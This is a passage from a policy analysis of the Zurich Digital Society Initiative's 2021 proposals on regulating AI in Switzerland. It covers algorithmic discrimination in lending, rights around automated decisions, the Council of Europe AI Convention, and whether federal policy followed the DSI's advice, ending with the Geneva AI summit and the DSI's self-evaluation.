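Even if the bank shows that its system never received the customer's gender, part-time work could be a proxy for it, meaning a neutral detail that correlates with a protected characteristic. Removing every possible proxy would make the system less accurate, and data protection law often discourages companies from collecting the data they would need to detect proxies.

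Thouvenin and Volz define the reversed burden slightly differently. The customer would have to show that a link to a protected characteristic is plausible, and the bank would have to prove that it had an objective and proportionate reason. The bank would then have to justify its use of part-time work, for instance by showing that this helps to predict repayment. Showing that it had never recorded her gender would probably not be enough.

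If she won, she could demand that the bank stop the discrimination, remedy it and pay damages. Thouvenin and Volz do not list a right to the loan itself.

She already has some rights to information. Since September 2023, companies have had to tell people about fully automated decisions that have legal consequences for them or significantly affect them. Unless she had expressly agreed to an automated decision, she could give her view and demand that a human review the refusal. She could also ask for the logic behind the decision. But these rights do not apply if a bank employee makes the final decision, even if the employee simply follows the system's recommendation. Thouvenin (2026) points out in *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz* that these rights have had hardly any practical importance so far because few companies fully automate such decisions.

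### How the white papers changed the proposals

The Center for Information Technology, Society, and Law (ITSL), the DSI's partner, worked out the details with the University of Basel from July 2021 to June 2024. Stiftung Mercator Schweiz funded the project, according to ITSL's *Comprehensible Algorithms*. The team was Thouvenin, Braun Binder, Stephanie Volz and Liliane Obrecht, who had all co-written the position paper. The team published seven white papers, three on transparency and one each on discrimination, manipulation, data protection and copyright.

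The position paper had offered one solution to discrimination by private companies. Thouvenin and Volz discussed three:

- **A general equal treatment act** would give the most complete protection. It would need clear grounds for justified unequal treatment and a threshold to exclude trivial cases, and parliament could limit it to fields such as work and consumption.
- **A new principle in the Data Protection Act** would forbid the processing of personal data in ways that lead to discrimination. This would be easier to introduce, and the federal data protection commissioner could enforce it. However, companies could justify a breach with the person's consent or an overriding interest, and the principle would not cover discrimination against whole groups.
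- **The Civil Code's protection of personality** could already cover discrimination if the courts interpreted it that way, but companies could justify a breach on similar grounds.

A new data protection principle fits poorly with the TA-SWISS study, which Thouvenin also co-wrote and which had advised against treating AI as a data protection problem. Thouvenin and Volz would also put the duty to disclose chatbots and other machines in the Data Protection Act, even though it should also apply to machines that process no personal data, such as some serving robots. They admit this is unsatisfactory but see no other law where it could go. A general AI act would be an obvious place for it.

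In *Transparenz*, Thouvenin and Volz (2024) also relaxed the labelling proposal. A company would not need to display a notice if people could tell from the circumstances that they were dealing with a machine, or if the company had designed the system to make this clear. They opposed a general duty to label AI-generated content, which the position paper had not discussed. They argued that people who use deepfakes to deceive will not label them, and that much content is made partly by humans and partly by machines.

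The DSI proposed extending the existing legal duty to inform people about automated decisions to largely automated ones, because employees often accept a system's suggestion without questioning it. This would help, for example, a loan applicant when an employee has merely signed off on the system's refusal.

Thouvenin was more hesitant by 2026. Private companies do not generally have to give reasons for their decisions, so he asked why they should have to disclose that a machine had made one. He wanted someone to examine whether the existing duty serves a purpose before parliament extended it. If parliament did extend it, he suggested covering decisions that are "essentially" automated. This was a clear retreat from the position paper, which required that people affected by such a decision be able to understand it.

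Thouvenin also changed his mind somewhat on data protection. The position paper had found that AI raised no fundamentally new questions in this area. In 2026 he still thought the law usually allowed companies to train AI models on personal data, but he recommended a rule that would expressly allow it, for legal certainty, provided the companies take sufficient measures to prevent anyone from extracting the data from the model. Such a rule would be specific to AI, so even Thouvenin does not think every rule has to be technology-neutral.

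The team finally asked for less on manipulation than the position paper had. In its slides for the closing event, ITSL (2024) relied on existing provisions of unfair competition law and the Civil Code. On liability, it kept to the earlier proposals, with changes to the Product Liability Act and to the rules for individual sectors.

### Would a general act leave fewer gaps?

If Switzerland only amends individual laws, some harmful systems may not fall under any of them. Even where a law applies, it may help only after the harm is done. The loan applicant has to suspect discrimination, ask for information and go to court. A risk-based act like the EU's could require checks and documentation before the bank used the system on customers.

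Thouvenin and Volz replied that general documentation duties would be unnecessary in many cases and insufficient in others. They would rather let companies decide what to document. If the burden of proof were reversed, a bank would have a strong incentive to keep good records, because it could lose in court without them. Courts can already order companies to hand over documents. Parliament could add duties for particular sectors, such as medical devices, and the details could be set out in technical standards, which are easier to update than laws.

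This is a good answer if Switzerland adopts the whole package. The loan applicant would need a new law, such as the equal treatment act, to reverse the burden of proof. If parliament rejected both that and a general AI act, the bank would have much less reason to document its system. The incentive also depends on whether customers sue, and most lack the time or money. Thouvenin and Volz therefore wanted civil society organisations to be able to bring cases, including claims for damages on behalf of many people.

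Even then, the courts would mostly deal with harm that had already happened. The position paper provides for approval procedures to check certain products in advance, but its examples don't include a bank's lending software.

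## How does the DSI take part in Swiss AI policy, and has policy followed its proposals?

Switzerland is following the main advice of the DSI's 2021 position paper. It is amending existing laws, mostly sector by sector, and has decided against copying the EU's AI Act. There is little evidence that it is doing so because of the DSI. The government has not taken up the proposed equal treatment act, and several other proposals are still undecided.

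### Courses, columns and outside posts

The DSI reaches politicians most directly through its Digital MasterClasses, which it has run since 2021 for members of the federal and cantonal parliaments. It runs them with Stiftung Mercator Schweiz and Parldigi, a cross-party group of federal parliamentarians interested in digital policy. Members can understand a bill better after a course without being told how to vote, so any effect on legislation is very hard to trace.

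The DSI also holds workshops for journalists, and its members write newspaper columns.

Some members have more influence through posts outside the DSI. Abraham Bernstein, the DSI's director, presided over NRP 77, the national research programme on digital transformation, which reported in June 2026. The programme belongs to the Swiss National Science Foundation, so its findings are not the DSI's.

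Federal officials have also attended DSI events. Thomas Schneider of the federal communications office took part in the 2021 workshop on AI law and later chaired the Council of Europe's committee on AI. That committee negotiated the treaty on which Swiss AI policy is now based.

### What the government has decided

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify this treaty, the AI Convention, which deals with AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention comes from the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the communications office (OFCOM, or BAKOM in German), describes the rest of the decision. The government will amend laws for particular sectors where it can. Rules for all sectors will cover only central matters of fundamental rights, such as data protection. Voluntary measures, such as industry agreements, will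 supplement the law.

Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, signed the convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025. It applies mainly to state bodies, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, an article from the Bern University of Applied Sciences. The Federal Council expected the convention to affect the private sector too, according to *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*, datenrecht.ch's summary of the Council's answer to a parliamentary question.

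The Federal Office of Justice is drafting the bill, with measures on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. On 28 October 2026 the government published an interim report and scheduled the consultation for spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). The parliament elected in October 2027 will therefore almost certainly debate the bill. The Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* still gives the earlier consultation date of the end of 2026.

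The October publication has two parts, neither of which creates legal duties. One is a report on current and planned measures in each sector, for which the communications office surveyed all federal offices. The other is a guide for a voluntary AI code, which business associations and companies can use as a "toolbox" for their own commitments.

### The 2021 proposals one by one

The most detailed guide to the bill so far is *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), a briefing by the Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) for a working meeting on 27 October 2025. It explains what the convention requires, what Swiss law already covers and what is still open. It does not commit the government to any particular rule, so some of the verdicts below could change when the draft bill appears.

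| Proposal in the 2021 position paper | Federal policy by November 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Amend existing laws instead of passing a general AI act | Changes by sector where possible, with cross-sector rules on fundamental rights | Matched |
| Do not copy the whole of the EU's AI Act | No direct adoption of the Act | Matched |
| Tell people when they are dealing with a machine | Required by the convention in some contexts; details left to the bill | Partly matched |
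| Explain important decisions to the people affected | Existing rights for fully automated decisions; extension under discussion | Partly matched |
| Pass a general equal treatment act | Search for narrower measures against discrimination by AI | Not taken up |
| Set up a public register of the authorities' systems | A stocktake of the authorities' use of AI, which is less than a permanent register | Undecided |
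| Make platforms disclose how they select content | Transparency duties in the planned law on communication platforms | Partly matched |
| Extend product liability to algorithmic systems | Not among the bill's announced main subjects | Undecided |
| Examine a general IT security law, or make technical standards binding | Role of technical standards under discussion | Undecided |
| Examine bans on remote biometric identification in public and on social scoring | Specific bans "premature" in 2025, but the question remains open | Partly matched |
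| Review a product's approval after significant changes | Possible new tests after significant changes under the convention | Undecided |

The government may regulate automated decisions more broadly than some of the paper's authors now want. The Federal Office of Justice writes that legislation seems necessary to cover partly automated decisions, such as those in which an employee takes a score into account. By 2026, Florent Thouvenin, one of the paper's authors, had become hesitant about extending the law to such decisions.

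The convention also requires states to ensure that people can challenge decisions that rest largely on AI. To make this possible, the system's workings must be documented and the relevant information passed on. This is close to the DSI's proposal that people should be told which data and criteria counted against them.

The gap is much wider on discrimination. Separate laws protect women and men at work and people with disabilities in some situations. In late 2024 the government proposed extending the disability law to all employment and improving access to private services. But Switzerland still has no general equal treatment act that a woman could rely on if a bank's software rejected her loan application.

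The convention will probably not give her one. It creates no new fundamental rights and leaves the scope of the Swiss ban on discrimination unchanged, but it requires protection to be as effective when AI is involved as when it is not. If Swiss law gives her no claim against a prejudiced loan officer, she may gain little from equally effective protection against software. The convention also requires measures to overcome inequalities, but lets states choose them.

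The office acknowledges that some people want a general equal treatment act, and that stronger anti-discrimination law would help with AI if there were the political will. Its own examples are narrower and consist of more transparency and a duty to analyse the risk of discrimination. Transparency might help the woman find out why the bank refused her, and a risk analysis might lead the bank to correct its software, but neither would necessarily give her a claim for damages.

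Policy on bans is closer to the DSI group's proposal than it appears, because the group had asked only for bans to be examined. The convention requires states to consider a ban or moratorium on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it leaves them to decide which uses these are. The office mentions emotion recognition and social scoring as candidates.

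A ban would affect the state and companies differently. Public authorities already need a legal basis to restrict fundamental rights and may never violate the core of a right. The office therefore considers a statutory ban for public authorities largely symbolic, since parliament could repeal it at any time. These constitutional limits don't apply to companies, so parliament would have to prohibit specific uses explicitly.

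### Where the government may go further than the DSI

The convention requires a framework for managing the risks of an AI system throughout its life. Those responsible must identify risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, reduce and document them, and repeat the assessment regularly. Where appropriate, they must test the system before its first use and after significant changes. The Council of Europe's committee has written an optional method for managing these risks, HUDERIA, which states may adapt.

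Swiss law already requires a data protection impact assessment when the processing of personal data poses a high risk. The Bundesamt für Justiz considers this insufficient for the convention because the requirement does not apply to systems that use no personal data, and the assessment does not necessarily cover discrimination.

Enforcement is also weak. There is no direct penalty for failing to carry out an assessment. The federal data protection commissioner can order one and threaten a fine of up to CHF 250,000, but first has to hear of the case. If a high risk remains after the assessment, a company must normally consult the commissioner, but it can consult its own data protection adviser instead. Companies therefore very rarely go to the commissioner.

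A new assessment that also applied to companies would depart from the DSI's approach, which relies mainly on courts acting after harm has occurred. A bank, for example, might have to check its lending software for bias before it refused anyone a loan. How much would change depends on how demanding the assessment is. The office warns against duplicating the existing assessment or making the procedure so cumbersome that it hinders practical use.

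### Did the DSI influence the government?

The matches between the DSI's proposals and federal policy do not show that the DSI influenced that policy. Federal officials already leaned towards using existing law before the DSI's workshop. In December 2019, a federal working group concluded that the Swiss legal framework was broadly adequate for AI. Switzerland also tends to prefer technology-neutral rules, which the government's 2025 overview describes as a stable foundation for dealing with AI. *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, a statement by economiesuisse, the country's main business federation, quotes that passage approvingly.

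Several other matches between the DSI's proposals and Swiss policy come from the convention. Switzerland has to address notices that tell people they are interacting with a machine, and consider bans, because it chose to ratify the convention. It would have had to do so without the DSI's proposals. Schneider's attendance at the workshop shows that the DSI had access to relevant officials. But he and the two other officials were already working on AI rules at the Council of Europe, so they may have influenced the academics at least as much as the reverse.

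The government's choices also count against a large effect. It agrees with the DSI mainly on points that officials and business also supported. It has not taken up the equal treatment act, a major change it was not already planning, whose adoption would have been much clearer evidence of influence. The DSI may still have had a modest effect by giving officials a detailed academic case for what they already preferred. Better evidence would be an official's account of changing course because of the paper, or an explanatory report that adopts one of its more unusual proposals.

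### Those who want more law, and those who want less

AlgorithmWatch CH has itself called for bans or moratoria on some uses, whereas the 2021 group called for an examination. The first call has a practical advantage, because a government can satisfy the second by examining the matter and doing nothing more. But a ban has to define exactly what it forbids, including any exceptions, and Switzerland has not yet done this.

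Digitale Gesellschaft, a Swiss digital rights association, has proposed a law on automated decisions that would apply across sectors and impose stricter duties on riskier systems. It would be a real alternative to both the DSI's approach and a general AI act. It would regulate what a system does to people, so it would not need to define AI, and it would leave fewer gaps between sectors. It would still have to specify how much of a decision a machine must make before the law applies, the same problem the Federal Office of Justice now faces with partly automated decisions.

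The business federation economiesuisse thinks existing laws can answer many of the questions AI raises. Its *KI in der Schweiz* (2026) argues that the law cannot define AI precisely, so attempts to regulate it as a technology either fail or need constant revision. It cites the continuing dispute over the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act.

This is a good argument against a law that depends on a definition of AI, but not against an equal treatment act or better rights to an explanation, which could apply whatever software a company uses. The claim that existing law is enough is also hard to reconcile with the gaps the Federal Office of Justice has found. But economiesuisse welcomed the government's decision, which includes some new law, so it disagrees with the DSI more about how much new law there should be than about the method.

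In May 2025 the National Council rejected a motion by the Green politician Raphaël Mahaim for a law on deepfakes, as datenrecht.ch reports. The Federal Council had opposed the motion, partly because it wanted to finish its overview of AI regulation first. The result fits Thouvenin and Volz's view of labelling, but it doesn't show that their work influenced the vote.

### Severe risks and the Geneva summit

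Most of these proposals concern particular uses of AI, such as lending, policing or advertising. They would do little about a very capable model that helped someone build a weapon or that its developers could no longer control. Such a model is not limited to one sector, and the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, so Swiss law alone has limited reach.

Switzerland can address these risks internationally when it hosts the next global AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Rösti had expressed interest in hosting at the first summit, in Bletchley Park, and again in Paris, according to a discussion paper by BAKOM (2026). The host is chosen by informal arrangement between the previous, current and next hosts. In New Delhi in February 2026, Schneider confirmed that Switzerland would host the summit (*From New Delhi to Geneva*).

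Politicians disagree about what the summit should achieve. In July 2026 Rösti called for international rules that are as lean as possible (*Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*, 2026). By October, according to Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026), National Council members from every parliamentary group were demanding that the summit focus on global risks. That month 30 members of both chambers founded a parliamentary group on AI (Inside IT, *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich*, 2026).

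The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories submitted a motion in the autumn session. It would instruct the government to use the summit to start negotiations on a binding treaty, as ambitious as possible, to control severe risks from especially capable AI. The Federal Council opposed the motion in November, though it shares part of the aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Parliament decides on motions and can overrule the government's recommendation.

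The agreement proposed in the motion differs from the AI Convention, which leaves each state to decide which uses of AI are unacceptable. That makes sense for social scoring, which a country can forbid at home. It works less well for a dangerous model developed elsewhere, because one country's restrictions do not protect it from another's failure. A treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness, so a Swiss initiative alone would not be enough. The case for trying anyway is that the host can help set the agenda, which a small country can rarely do.

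DSI researchers have said little in this debate that would help parliament decide. In 2023, Thouvenin was sceptical of a pause in AI development, but today's systems are far more capable, so that is weak evidence of what he would say now.

In Netzwoche's *Wie Bevölkerung, Unternehmen und Politik die KI-Zukunft gestalten können* (2026), Karsten Donnay, professor of digital democracy at the University of Zurich, speaking for himself and not for the DSI, said that technology is neutral in itself and that what matters is how people use it and where they set limits. He thought AI was probably the most fundamental change to society since smartphones, and that the discussion about which uses are acceptable had yet to take place. His view suits decisions about lending or surveillance, but the motion also concerns systems that might cause great harm without anyone choosing to use them that way.

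### The DSI measures itself

The DSI devoted its sixth Strategy Lab, in 2026, to its own impact. The core group was Markus Christen, Jean-Michel Hatt and the research associate Anna Schorn. They used a survey, citation data and membership figures to study when interdisciplinary research succeeds, with the DSI as their case study.

According to the Digital Society Initiative's *Sixth DSI Strategy Lab*, 398 members rated statements about interdisciplinary work, of whom 93 per cent felt comfortable in interdisciplinary settings and half saw barriers in careers and university structures. The first result is unsurprising, since people who dislike such work have little reason to join the DSI. The second is more informative because it comes from people who tend to favour such work. However, only about a quarter of the members answered, and they may be unusually committed.

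Other fields appear to use DSI research, since between 67 and 88 per cent of citations, depending on the research area, came from outside that area. These figures would mean more alongside the same figures for Zurich researchers who do not belong to the DSI. They also depend on how narrowly the group defined each area, because a narrower definition counts more citations as coming from outside.

The group also counted how many members the communities share. Digital Publics and Health, for example, have 11 members in common, 7 per cent of one community and 9 per cent of the other. Shared members make it easier for ideas to spread, but the count does not show whether the communities work together.

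On 2 and 3 June, 18 people from research, funding bodies and science policy discussed the results in Herzogenbuchsee. According to the Digital Society Initiative's *When Is Interdisciplinary Research Effective?* (2026), they considered scientific, social and institutional impact, and asked whether each could be measured and what risks measuring it would bring. The DSI published the resulting position paper, *Conditions for Success in Interdisciplinary Research*, that autumn.

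The lab focused on research, teaching and university structures, so its survey and citation counts cannot show whether the MasterClasses changed how anyone legislates or whether the 2021 paper affected the government's decision. To find out, the DSI would have to interview the officials and members of parliament involved, preferably using an outside interviewer, and compare drafts from before and after its advice.
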